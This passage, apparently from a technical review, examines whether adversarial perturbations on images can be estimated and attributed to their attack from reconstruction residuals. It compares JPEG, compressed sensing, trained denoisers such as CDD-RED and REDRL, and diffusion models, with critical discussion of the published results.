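The networks made most of their errors on weak attacks, with errors becoming more frequent as the perturbation budget shrank. They also made more errors on ℓ2 PGD than on the ℓ∞ attacks.

The difference between the norms may come mostly from perturbation strength. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet50, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, which is larger than three of the four ℓ2 budgets. At ε = 8/255 the ℓ2 size is about 12, six times the largest ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 perturbations were therefore among the faintest in the experiment, and the results don't show whether they would be harder to recognise at equal strength.

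To make the task harder, Nicholson and Emanuele then added ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Accuracy on the true perturbations hardly fell, but on JPEG residuals it dropped from 85.05% to 72.11%. Within ℓ2 PGD, the networks trained on residuals tended to misclassify everything except the largest budgets. If all classes were the same size, the JPEG accuracies would equal about 14.5 classes' worth of correct answers out of 17 before the change and 15.1 out of 21 after it, so adding four classes gained less than one class's worth of correct answers.

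The length of the perturbation explains much of this. PGD usually uses nearly its whole budget, so the true perturbation's length is close to ε, and 0.25 is easy to tell from 0.3. In a residual, leakage from the image obscures that length. If JPEG's error is 4 grey levels per value, the leakage has an ℓ2 size of about 6, roughly twenty times either budget. The network then has to estimate the perturbation's strength from areas where the leakage is low, such as smooth ones.

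Labeling a PGD image with ε = 2/255 as "PGD, 4/255" counts as an error in these scores, just as labeling it "Square" would. Accuracy at naming the algorithm alone is probably higher than 85%, but they don't report it. They suggest predicting ε as a number in future work, so that small errors would be penalized less than large ones.

Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds each value to a whole grey level, which would erase much of the faintest attacks, as with the panda. An ℓ2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 0.16 of a level. Nicholson and Emanuele do not say whether they rounded their attacked images. If they kept the fractions, the residuals contained information that an investigator with a saved file would not have.

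### Two checks for shortcuts

Nicholson and Emanuele looked for two wrong reasons the classifier might score well. One was that each attack might degrade image quality by a characteristic amount, in which case the network might only be measuring noise. For every attacked image, they plotted mean squared error against structural similarity, a measure designed to follow human judgements of image quality. They saw no obvious clusters by attack, though they add that this does not rule the explanation out.

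FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so its mean squared error is close to 1, 4, 16 or 64 squared grey levels, depending on the class. A network that measured only the strength of the noise could therefore estimate ε well. Using strength this way is legitimate because the budget is part of the answer, but it means that the 17-class score partly reflects how well the network measures noise strength.

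The other possible shortcut was the wrong label that the victim gives. If PGD tended to make the victim label fish as aeroplanes and Square made it label them as trucks, the attack classifier could have learned to recognise the false label instead of the attack. The researchers compared the two attacks over all ten classes and all four budgets and found similar distributions of wrong labels. For example, the most common wrong label for photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, was the same under both attacks. This makes the shortcut unlikely for PGD and Square, but the researchers did not show the comparison for the other attacks.

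### Attack naming as a measure of the estimate

Nicholson and Emanuele measure whether a network can identify an attack from its residual. A poor estimate of the perturbation can pass this test, so passing it doesn't establish their conclusion that JPEG can provide "a good estimate of the perturbation".

A residual can be enough to identify the attack even when it is a poor estimate of the perturbation δ. Suppose a reconstruction method always returned −δ. Its error would be twice that of assuming no perturbation, yet a network trained on these residuals could classify attacks as well as one trained on δ, because reversing the signs loses no information. A residual of 0.1δ could also be enough to identify the attack perfectly, despite missing 90% of the perturbation. Conversely, an estimate might be right in nearly every pixel but lack the faint regularity that distinguishes PGD from FGSM.

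At small budgets, the network probably named the attack correctly even when the residual was a poor estimate of the perturbation. At ε = 1/255, the error from JPEG compression at quality 75 is normally much larger than the perturbation in a detailed photograph. The residual can still be accurate at some frequencies in the smooth parts of the image, and that may be enough for the network to identify the attack.

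They had the true perturbation and the residual for every image but report neither the pixel error between them nor how well their signs agreed, so how close the residuals were to the perturbations is unknown. The 85% shows that JPEG residuals retain information specific to the attack and budget in a form that a network can learn.

### Whether a residual is needed

The residual is computed entirely from the attacked image, so it can't contain information that the image lacks. A perfect classifier would do at least as well with the image itself. The 30-point advantage of JPEG residuals must therefore arise because they are easier for a network to learn from. Subtracting the reconstruction removes most of the photograph, which the network would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

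Nicholson and Emanuele take their result as a sign that classifying attacked images directly is not enough, although it worked for large perturbations. The spread of ±15.62 around the 54.84% average makes this less certain. At least one of the four runs must have scored over 62%, so the same network on the same images could do considerably better or worse depending on its random start. Their stopping rule may have contributed to the spread. Training ended after four checks without improvement, 400 batches apart, which is less than two passes through the data. It could have stopped before a slower run learned to detect the perturbation, though they judged from the training curves that the runs had converged.

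Souri and colleagues found a similar gap in 2021. They tested whether a network could distinguish clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones and identify which of five attacks had been used. Its accuracy was 57.5% when it received only the images and 94.2% when it also received the true perturbation.

In the same year, Goebel and colleagues got much better results from attacked images. They used ImageNet photographs and 13 classes: untampered images, plus 12 combinations of attack (FGSM or PGD), settings and victim network (ResNet50 or the older VGG16). Their classifier, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, reached 92.8% without any residual.

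They also tried a fixed residual, a Laplacian filter that adds up a pixel's eight neighbours and subtracts eight times the pixel itself. Apart from a factor of −8, this is the residual of a reconstruction that replaces every pixel with the average of its neighbours. The table gives their average accuracy per class, in per cent.

| Task | Attacked image | Laplacian residual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untampered or attacked | 92.1 | 95.5 |
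| Untampered, FGSM or PGD | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| Untampered, ResNet50 victim or VGG16 victim | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| All 13 classes | 92.8 | 76.6 |

The residual made the attack algorithm easier to identify but the victim model harder to identify. Much of the residual's lower score over 13 classes came from confusing the same attack on ResNet50 and on VGG16. Nicholson and Emanuele used only one victim, so this kind of confusion could not lower their score. The two experiments are compatible if a residual makes the algorithm easier to see but discards some information specific to the victim.

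Some details of an attack, such as the number of steps PGD took, may not be recoverable from either attacked images or their Laplacian residuals. When the true number was 8, 12 or 16, Goebel and colleagues' estimates had a typical error of 4.17 steps from attacked images and 3.66 from residuals. Always answering 12 would have given an error of about 3.3. Their estimates of PGD's step size, which was 1, 2 or 3 grey levels, were better than a constant guess, and were more accurate from attacked images than from residuals.

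Guo, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning*, provide further evidence that raw images can be enough to identify the attack. They attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack against five victim models, and a pretrained network identified both attack and victim with an average accuracy of 97.9%, against about 7% by chance. But their FGSM and PGD budgets ran from 10/255 to 200/255. The smallest is larger than any ℓ∞ budget in the Imagenette experiment, and the largest covers most of the range from black to white, so the network had a much stronger signal to classify.

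Pretraining could explain a large part of the difference between these studies, since a pretrained network does not have to learn filters for edges and textures while also learning to detect a faint pattern. The studies also differed in their attacks, budgets and number of classes. Repeating the Imagenette experiment with pretrained weights would show how much of JPEG's advantage remains.

Several groups had trained networks to name attacks before Nicholson and Emanuele's 2023 paper, and Souri and colleagues had done it with true perturbations as part of the input. This contradicts Nicholson and Emanuele's description of their work as the first direct demonstration that perturbations can be classified by attack. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, had also shown that a small network could distinguish FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.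 Its accuracy was 70–78% when all three attacks used the ℓ2 norm and 50–58% when FGSM and DeepFool used ℓ∞ instead, against 33% for guessing. It could not recover some settings at all, including the budget of ℓ∞ FGSM in one of the tests. The 2023 paper adds a comparison of JPEG and compressed-sensing residuals with the true perturbation.

### JPEG compared with compressed sensing

JPEG's lead over compressed sensing is almost 30 percentage points, many times the variation between runs. Nicholson and Emanuele think JPEG may do better because it is based on human vision, and they suggest building its perceptual parts into a trained reconstruction network. They also cite Pestana and colleagues' finding that perturbations are strongest in JPEG's brightness channel.

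That is a reasonable guess, but the 55% may simply come from a poorly tuned reconstruction. The paper reports only one accuracy for compressed sensing and omits both λ and the share of pixels sampled, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

The two JPEG results are more informative. Quality 25 uses quantization steps about four times as large as quality 75 does, yet the accuracies differ by only 0.56 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The difference would probably be larger if the networks depended on the medium frequencies, where the two residuals differ most. The networks may have relied mainly on the finest detail, which ends up in the residual at either quality. Filtering the residuals before training would be a simple way to test this.

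Training on compressed-sensing residuals gave almost the same average accuracy at naming the attack as training on raw attacked images, but the results were more consistent. The compressed-sensing runs were all close to 55%, while the runs on attacked images varied widely, and the best of those beat the compressed-sensing average by at least 7 points. The comparison did not include non-local means or BM3D, which separate noise from texture better than JPEG does.

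### One victim and a closed list of attacks

Every perturbation in the Imagenette experiment came from attacking the same ResNet50. A network trained on these examples may have learned what PGD looks like in general, or only what it looks like against that model.

The second possibility is a real concern, because perturbations carry information about the victim model. Yao and colleagues found that a network could infer a victim's characteristics from attacks on it. Their dataset covered 135 victim models, one for every combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of pruning (removing weights from a network). Guo and colleagues found that attacks on VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs, were slightly harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on attacks against one victim might therefore work for a similar model but do worse for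 a very different one. Nicholson and Emanuele did not test a second victim.

They also had no class for unattacked images. Their classifier is meant for images already known to be adversarial, perhaps because a person can see that the label is wrong. If a clean photograph were included by mistake, its JPEG residual would consist entirely of leakage, and the network would still classify it as an attack. A clean class can be added, but it introduces other errors. When Goebel and colleagues classified images directly, without a residual, their network misclassified 11% of untampered photographs as the weakest FGSM attack on VGG16.

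An unfamiliar attack causes the same problem, because the classifier must choose one of its 17 classes and may do so with high confidence. Nicholson and Emanuele suggest training with an entropic loss, which teaches a network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when an input belongs to none of them. The network would need examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, and an attack unlike those examples could still fool it. Dotter and colleagues had also left out an "unknown" class and recommended adding one in later experiments.

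An attacker could also deliberately disguise an attack. Nicholson and Emanuele acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test attacks designed to survive JPEG or to make the attack algorithm harder to identify.

### Follow-up work through 2026

No one appears to have published a replication of the comparison between JPEG and compressed-sensing residuals. Later work has addressed some of the problems the comparison left open, usually without using these residuals.

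Guo and colleagues predicted the attack's main setting as a number, as the Imagenette paper proposed for budgets. Their initial tests, which gave each combination of three attacks, five victims and 20 settings its own class (300 in all), show why this is useful. Accuracy on ImageNet was 61% overall, but 94% for FGSM, 63% for PGD and only 26% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner setting was "confidence", the margin by which the wrong label should win. It is only loosely related to the size of the perturbation, whereas FGSM's budget shows in almost every pixel.

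The final system has separate outputs for the attack, the victim and the setting. It identified the attack correctly 99.8% of the time and the victim 97.8% of the time, and its typical error on the setting was 6.8. For FGSM and PGD, this error is in grey levels, and always guessing the middle budget would be off by about 58. An error of 6.8 levels is small by comparison, but it is nearly as large as the biggest ℓ∞ budget in the Imagenette experiment. When unattacked images were added as an extra class, the system still chose the correct attack or "no attack" 99.8% of the time.

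*ReLATE+* (2025) classifies attacks on time-series data, rather than images, as either gradient methods, such as FGSM and AutoPGD, or methods that search for the boundary between two labels, such as DeepFool and Boundary Attack. An attack missing from the training data is more likely to fit one of these two broad groups than one of 17 narrow classes, but the result is less specific.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which studies software that detects network intrusions, was still limited to a closed list of attacks. Its classifier, made of decision trees, named eight attacks with 97% accuracy. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool were among the easiest to recognise, and two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack were among the hardest. According to the paper, this score covers only the attacks generated for the study and is not evidence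 that the classifier could recognise a new one.

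## Experiments with trained reconstruction networks

JPEG and compressed sensing follow fixed rules about which detail to discard, but a neural network can learn such rules from examples. The network is usually trained on pairs of clean photographs and attacked copies until its output for each attacked copy resembles the clean photograph. It may do worse on attacks that were not in the training set. The training loss matters just as much, because some losses can be low when the network restores labels or identifies attacks, even if it recovers the perturbation badly.

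### The 2017 competition denoiser

Google Brain organised a competition for the NIPS 2017 conference in which teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The winning defence, as described by Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, was a network that predicts the perturbation directly. It takes the attacked image x' and returns δ̂, and subtracting one from the other gives the reconstruction:

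x̂ = x' − δ̂

A team from Tsinghua University considered it easier to predict the perturbation than to reconstruct the whole image. An ordinary denoising autoencoder passes the image through a narrow middle section, which loses fine detail. The team used a U-net, which has extra connections that carry this detail past the narrow section.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) reports the full experiments. They trained on 210,000 attacked ImageNet images, made with FGSM and an iterated version of it at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Their first loss was a pixel loss, the absolute difference between x̂ and x. The table gives this error on new photographs and the percentage of attacked images that the victim model, Inception v3, then labelled correctly.

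| Reconstruction | Error, clean image | Error, ε = 4/255 | Error, ε = 16/255 | Correct labels, ε = 4/255 | Correct labels, ε = 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| U-net | 0.0150 | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 20.0 | 13.8 |

The first row gives the size of the perturbation, which is also the error of guessing that there was no perturbation. At ε = 16/255 the U-net's error is 62% lower than that, but at 4/255 it is only 21% lower. The U-net's error is almost the same with a strong attack, a weak attack or no attack, which suggests that most of it is image leakage. The autoencoder leaks so much that at 4/255 its error is twice the size of the perturbation.

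The U-net's estimates still worked well for a victim model that was not in the training set. They removed 60% of the pixel error for attacks on Inception v4 at 16/255, although the training set did include the attack algorithms.

The autoencoder restored far more labels than the U-net, despite having more than twice the pixel error. To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the difference between the victim's internal values for denoised and clean images. The U-net had removed much of the perturbation, but the effect of the remainder grew from layer to layer. By the last layer, it was close to the effect of the original attack and much larger than that of random noise.

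They therefore changed the loss to compare the victim's internal values for x̂ and x instead of their pixels. The version that compared label scores restored 75.2% of labels at 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255. But its denoised images had more pixel noise than the attacked images, which makes the residual a worse estimate of the perturbation than zero.

Liao and colleagues also plotted the predicted perturbation against the true one, value by value, and fitted a straight line. A perfect estimate would have a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 for the pixel-trained network, which removed only part of the perturbation. It was above 1 for the score-trained network, whose predictions were widely scattered. They concluded that the score-trained network removes some of the attack and adds a new pattern that pushes the classifier towards the right label. The competition entry used a closely related loss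 based on the last convolutional layer. Its output has the form of a predicted perturbation, but it was not trained for pixel accuracy.

### REDRL and the attack-class loss

Souri and colleagues wanted residuals that would identify the attack. Their 2021 system, REDRL (Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning), has a reconstruction network that returns x̂, and a separate classifier that receives both the residual and the attacked image. The reconstruction network has no shortcut from input to output, so that the perturbation cannot simply pass through it. Training reduces a weighted sum of four losses:

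- The reconstruction loss is the absolute pixel difference between x̂ and x, with a weight of 0.01.
- The feature loss compares x̂ and x inside VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet, with a weight of 0.1.
- The image-class loss, with a weight of 1, penalises x̂ if a classifier trained on clean images does not give it the same label as x.
- The attack-class loss, also with a weight of 1, penalises wrong answers from the attack classifier.

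The weights alone don't show how much each loss contributes, because the losses have different scales. But the attack-class loss also trains the reconstruction network, so the residual depends partly on the attack labels.

The attack classifier distinguished six classes: clean images, PGD, DeepFool, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and small patches with an ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, adding the residual raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 94.2%, the same as adding the true perturbation. The next table gives the results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes and 64×64-pixel images. In every column the classifier also received the attacked image, and the last column is for a version trained without the image-class loss.

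| Class | Attacked image only | True perturbation | Residual | Residual, no image-class loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 62.5 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| PGD | 88.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| DeepFool | 53.2 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 66.3 | 60.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 24.2 | 92.7 | 57.7 | 43.0 |
| Patch | 73.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Total | 59.4 | 95.7 | 85.5 | 82.7 |

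For DeepFool, the classifier did better with the residual (75.3%) than with the true perturbation (64.0%). As with the JPEG residuals, the advantage must come from how the information was presented, because the residual contains no information that isn't already in the attacked image. The reconstruction network had learned to produce residuals in which DeepFool was easy to recognise. In an extreme case, the network could darken one corner pixel of x̂ whenever the input looked like a DeepFool image. The residual would then have a bright corner, the classifier would identify the attack correctly, and the pixel loss would hardly change. There is no sign that REDRL did anything this crude, but its residual mixes an estimate of δ with a signal for the classifier.

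Souri and colleagues suggest that DeepFool and the two Carlini-Wagner attacks were harder on Tiny ImageNet because the image classifiers there were less accurate, which made the image-class loss less informative. Their ablation only partly supports this. Adding the image-class loss helped with the Carlini-Wagner attacks but lowered DeepFool's score from 93.8% to 75.3%. Every version they tested kept the attack-class loss. Training the reconstruction without that loss, and then training a classifier on the residuals, would have shown how much the attack labels influenced the residuals.

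The victim models' labels for the reconstructed images are further evidence that an attack can be recognised without an accurate reconstruction. On Tiny ImageNet, the victim models labelled only 26–38% of the reconstructed PGD images correctly, compared with about 65–68% of clean images, yet the attack classifier recognised PGD 99.9% of the time. The reconstructions were evidently better on CIFAR-10, where the victim models labelled 91–93% of the reconstructed PGD images correctly. But Souri and colleagues did not report the distance between the residual and the true perturbation on either dataset.

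### CDD-RED and the attack's effect

Gong and colleagues did measure that distance. Their system, CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising for reverse engineering of deceptions), also aims for an estimate that affects a classifier in the same way as the true perturbation. It uses DnCNN, a standard denoising network, which they trained on 37,500 attacked ImageNet images. These came from PGD, FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack against five victim models. Each training step works as follows:

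1. The denoiser turns the attacked image x' into x̂, and subtraction gives the residual δ̂ = x' − x̂.
2. The software adds δ̂ to the clean photograph x, which gives a re-created attack, x + δ̂.
3. A fixed classifier, VGG19, processes x̂, x, x + δ̂ and x'.
4. The loss combines the pixel difference between x̂ and x with the classifier's disagreement between x̂ and x, and between x + δ̂ and x'.

Gong and colleagues call the classifier part of the loss "prediction alignment" and weight it by λ = 0.025. Computing it during training requires the clean photograph, but the trained denoiser uses only the attacked image.

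They also transformed the training images at random. Blurring or recolouring would alter the perturbation, so they considered only spatial changes, such as rotation. They chose CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, and cropping with padding. Both changes lowered the pixel error and improved the agreement between labels. For the alignment loss, they left out any transformation that changed VGG19's label.

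The evaluation has three levels. At the pixel level, it uses the average ℓ2 distance between x̂ and x, which is also the error in δ̂. At the prediction level, benign agreement is the share of images for which the victim classifier gives x̂ and x the same label, and adversarial agreement is the share for which it gives x + δ̂ and x' the same label. At the attribution level, it compares heat maps from Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contribute most to a label. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a ptarmigan as a shower curtain. If the estimated perturbation is good, adding it to the clean image should produce a heat map for "shower curtain" that highlights the same regions as the heat map for the real attack.

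The main test compared CDD-RED with plain denoising, which uses only the pixel loss, and denoised smoothing, an existing defence that adds benign agreement to the pixel loss but doesn't use adversarial agreement.

| Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Benign agreement | 42.80% | 86.64% | 85.71% |
| Adversarial agreement | 71.97% | 72.47% | 80.43% |
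| Distance between the victim's scores for x̂ and x | 47.81 | 37.21 | 37.07 |
| Distance between the victim's scores for x + δ̂ and x' | 115.09 | 150.02 | 78.21 |

Plain denoising had the lowest pixel error, but CDD-RED best reproduced the attack's effect. CDD-RED's heat maps also overlapped more with the true ones.

### How large the pixel errors are

An error of 13.04 is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale and the size of the perturbations. The budgets were large, with ε ranging from 1/255 to just under 40/255 for PGD and just under 20/255 for FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack used confidence settings from 1 to 20. In a separate test on PGD images, the perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 20.60. Gong and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, but this size is consistent with pixel values from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would mean changes of about a twentieth of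 a grey level in a typical ImageNet picture, far below the smallest budget.

A perturbation size of 20.60 corresponds to about 13.5 grey levels per value for 224-by-224 colour images on the 0-to-1 scale. CDD-RED's error in this test was 11.73, or about 7.7 levels, which is 57% of the perturbation's size. The estimate was clearly better than guessing zero, but its error still had about a third of the perturbation's energy.

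The main test is harder to judge because the average size of its perturbations is unreported. FGSM perturbations at 10/255, about the middle of the range tested, have an ℓ2 norm of roughly 15, and Carlini-Wagner perturbations are usually much smaller. If the test used the three attacks equally often, the average norm might be around 13. CDD-RED's error of 13.04 would then be about the same as the error from predicting no perturbation at all, although plain denoising, at 9.32, would still be better.

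The PGD test also showed that a method can restore the true labels while estimating the perturbation poorly. Gong and colleagues ran PGD on the attacked images to restore their true labels, and treated the changes as an estimate of the attack. This method used the true label, the victim model and the perturbation budget. The strongest version restored 99.8% of the labels, but its pixel error was 27.53, a third larger than the perturbation. Adding its estimate to the clean image reproduced the attacked image's label only 4.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for CDD-RED.

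### Why the smallest error did not best preserve the effect

Pixel error weights every mistake equally, but a classifier is much more sensitive to some changes than to others. In the linear example with 150,528 values, a perturbation with aligned signs moved the output by about 47, and one with random signs moved it by only 0.12. If a denoiser leaves 40% of the aligned perturbation in the image, the output is off by about 19. If another denoiser removes the whole perturbation but adds random static 60% as large, its pixel error is 50% larger than the first denoiser's, but the output is off by only about 0.07.

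A pixel loss also favors small estimates of the perturbation. When it is unclear from the image whether the attacker raised or lowered a pixel's value, an estimate near zero keeps the expected pixel error low. The estimate therefore tends to be too weak, as Liao and colleagues found with their pixel-trained network, and subtracting it leaves part of a strong attack in the image. This would explain why plain denoising restored so few labels in the main test. A weak estimate can also fail to reproduce the attack when added to the clean photograph.

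CDD-RED's ablation shows what the alignment loss gains and costs. All four versions in the table use the transformed training images.

| Weight λ of the alignment loss | Pixel error | Benign agreement | Adversarial agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.92 | 47.61% | 73.37% |
| 0.0125 | 12.79 | 81.00% | 78.25% |
| 0.025 | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |
| 0.05 | 14.85 | 85.56% | 79.94% |

With λ = 0, CDD-RED is plain denoising with transformed images, and it beat plain denoising without them on all three measures. Raising λ to 0.025 nearly doubled benign agreement and added 7 points of adversarial agreement, but raised pixel error by 46%.

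Agreement can increase without the residual getting closer to the true perturbation. Suppose the estimate is exactly twice the perturbation, δ̂ = 2δ. The reconstruction is then x − δ, which a classifier will often label correctly because it has moved away from the wrong label. The re-created attack is x + 2δ, a stronger version of the original that will often get the same wrong label. Both kinds of agreement can therefore be perfect even though the pixel error is as large as it would be for an estimate of zero. The slope above 1 in Liao and colleagues' score-trained network suggests that training can produce this kind of overestimate.

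The perturbation estimated from the residual also depends partly on the classifier that guides training. When Gong and colleagues replaced VGG19 with a ResNet50 trained to resist attacks, the pixel error fell to 10.09, but benign agreement fell to 57.88% and adversarial agreement to 71.02%. An ordinary ResNet50 gave results close to those with VGG19.

### Attacks missing from the training set

Gong and colleagues first varied the attack's strength by adding 0% to 100% of each perturbation, in steps of 20%, to the clean photograph before passing it to the denoisers. CDD-RED's estimates came closest to the true effect on the victim model's accuracy and scores. Plain denoising estimated the pixel changes more accurately than CDD-RED for perturbations below 40% strength, and denoised smoothing greatly overestimated them. A weakened perturbation has the same pattern as the original, so the experiment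 tested the denoisers on unfamiliar strengths, not unfamiliar attack algorithms.

The 0% case is a clean photograph, which none of the denoisers saw as an input during training. On a mixed set with equal shares of attacked, clean and randomly noised images, CDD-RED raised the victim's accuracy from 63.08% to 89.11%. CDD-RED therefore does little damage to the label of a clean photograph included by mistake, although the residual will still contain leakage.

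The tests with other attacks are more informative. AutoAttack is largely PGD, but two of the four victim models in its test were new. Feature Attack is less like the training attacks. The Wasserstein attack limits how much brightness moves between pixels and how far it moves, rather than how much each pixel changes.

| Attack | Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
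| AutoAttack | Pixel error | 6.41 | 16.64 | 8.81 |
| | Benign agreement | 84.69% | 92.64% | 94.58% |
| | Adversarial agreement | 85.53% | 83.30% | 88.39% |
| Feature Attack | Pixel error | 5.51 | 16.14 | 7.99 |
| | Benign agreement | 82.90% | 90.75% | 93.25% |
| | Adversarial agreement | 26.97% | 35.84% | 63.48% |
| Wasserstein | Pixel error | 9.79 | 17.38 | 11.66 |
| | Benign agreement | 92.50% | 96.20% | 97.50% |
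| | Adversarial agreement | 35.00% | 37.10% | 37.50% |

CDD-RED restored more than 93% of the labels for all three attacks. It re-created the attacks much less consistently, with rates of 88% for AutoAttack, 63% for Feature Attack and 38% for the Wasserstein attack. Cleaning the image seems to transfer to new attacks better than estimating the perturbation does. Gong and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Wasserstein attack to low benign agreement, but in their own figures adversarial agreement is low, not benign agreement.

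We can't judge how good these estimates are from the pixel errors, because the perturbation sizes are again missing. Denoised smoothing has an error of at least 16 on every ImageNet test, whatever the attack, and most of that is probably leakage. CDD-RED did worse on an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the denoiser, which is a separate problem from unfamiliar attacks.

Gong and colleagues also applied the denoiser, without retraining, to CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD at ε = 8/255. CDD-RED's error was 1.52. A perturbation within this budget can have an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, and Liu and Wei (2025) measured an average of 1.08 for PGD in another experiment with the same dataset and budget, reported in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Unless the perturbations in Gong and colleagues' test were unusually large, CDD-RED's estimate was worse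 than guessing zero, yet its adversarial agreement was 99.55%. Plain denoising had a lower error, 0.94, but restored only 9.90% of the labels, compared with 71.80% for CDD-RED.

The recovered perturbations can also fool models that the attacker did not target. Gong and colleagues estimated perturbations from PGD attacks on ResNet50 and tried them on four other networks. CDD-RED's estimates succeeded in 77.5–90% of cases, compared with 66.5–86% for plain denoising. This confirms that the residuals contain patterns that mislead classifiers in general, but Gong and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the true perturbations in this test.

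In one example, CDD-RED matched a PGD attack against AlexNet, a network missing from the training set, to a similar known attack without using a trained attack classifier. Gong and colleagues reconstructed the image, attacked the reconstruction with each method in a library of known attacks, and computed a residual for each result. The residual most similar to the original one came from PGD against VGG19. This match identified the attack algorithm correctly, and VGG19 is the network in the library most similar in design to AlexNet. The approach is promising for unknown attacks because it finds the nearest match instead of requiring an exact identification, but one example is weak evidence of how often it works.

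More recent work on trained reconstruction has mostly measured restored labels. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (*Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, 2025) trained a network to translate attacked images into clean ones, then tested it on new attacks and other victim models. A single model raised accuracy from near zero to an average of 72%. They measure transfer as one minus the ratio of accuracy on a new attack to accuracy on the training attack, so lower is better. For example, a network trained on FGSM that restored 80% of labels for FGSM and 72% for DeepFool would score 0.1. This score can't distinguish a residual that is close to the perturbation from one that is mainly leakage. They also report PSNR, which is more useful for judging a residual.

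### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise in many small steps. To clean an attacked image, the software adds enough noise to swamp the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise. The model needs only clean photographs for training, so the method is attack-agnostic in the same sense as the JPEG residuals of Nicholson and Emanuele.

Liu and Wei found that the diffusion model's outputs were further from the clean photographs than the attacked images were, although researchers had often explained the method's success by saying that it moves images back towards the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with PGD at ε = 8/255, the ℓ2 distance from the clean images grew from 1.08 to 3.64. On ImageNet, with attacks at ε = 4/255, it grew from 3.54 to 17.71. If the residuals were used as estimates of the perturbation, their error would therefore be about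 3.4 times (CIFAR-10) and 5 times (ImageNet) that of guessing zero.

The outputs also looked less like the clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. As a group, however, the outputs were closer to clean photographs than the attacked images were, by a standard measure of similarity between sets of images. A diffusion model can thus return a convincing picture of a horse whose mane and background differ from the original. A classifier can often still recognize the horse, but the residual includes every changed detail.

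Random noise of the same budget gave almost the same result as the attack, with the distance growing from 1.00 to 3.60. The distance fell only for much larger changes. With random noise of up to 32/255, it fell from 4.02 to 3.82, and at 128/255 it fell from 16.05 to 9.31. (Liu and Wei's table labels the smaller level 16/255, but the measured sizes match 32/255, the value in their text.) A diffusion residual might therefore be somewhat useful for very strong perturbations but not for faint ones.

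Most of the distance comes from the random noise that the method adds. Liu and Wei estimated that this noise affects the output about 170 times as much as small differences between input images do. When they used the same random noise for every input, the model reduced the average distance of a group of slightly perturbed images from the group's centre from 1.00 to 0.24. So the model removes most of a small random perturbation, even though its output is far from the clean photograph.

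The two findings fit together if R(x) stands for the model's output for a clean image with a particular choice of noise. The residual is then

δ̂ = [δ − (R(x') − R(x))] + [x − R(x)]

The first bracket is the part of the perturbation that the model removed, which is most of it when the perturbation is small and random. The second is leakage, the difference between the clean photograph and the model's reconstruction of it. On CIFAR-10 the leakage has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.6 and so roughly 11 times the energy of the perturbation. The investigator can't subtract it, because that would require the clean photograph.

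Repeating the process with new random noise and averaging the residuals would help, but probably not enough. The model's changes to the same image under different noise had an average correlation of 0.22, so they were partly the same each time. By a rough calculation, averaging many runs would reduce a leakage of 3.6 to about 1.7, still more than the perturbation's 1.08. A deterministic version of the method doesn't solve the problem either, as it had an error of 2.81.

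Liu and Wei's analysis also suggests that a diffusion model strongly shrinks perturbations that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves those that resemble ordinary variation between photographs. JPEG and sparse reconstruction share this limitation, though they rely on wave patterns instead of a learned model of what photographs look like.

Making classifiers more accurate can conflict with estimating the perturbation. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *NADD*, added more noise at both stages of the diffusion process, with a correction to keep the result close to the input. Their classifier labelled 44.23% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the previous record. The extra noise helps remove the perturbation, but unless the correction fully compensates, the model must also reconstruct more of the photograph.

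## Evidence from defences, detectors and adaptive attacks

Most researchers who reconstruct attacked images want to restore the correct label or detect the attack, and they report how often they succeed. Few compare the residual with the true perturbation, so their results are only indirect evidence about residuals.

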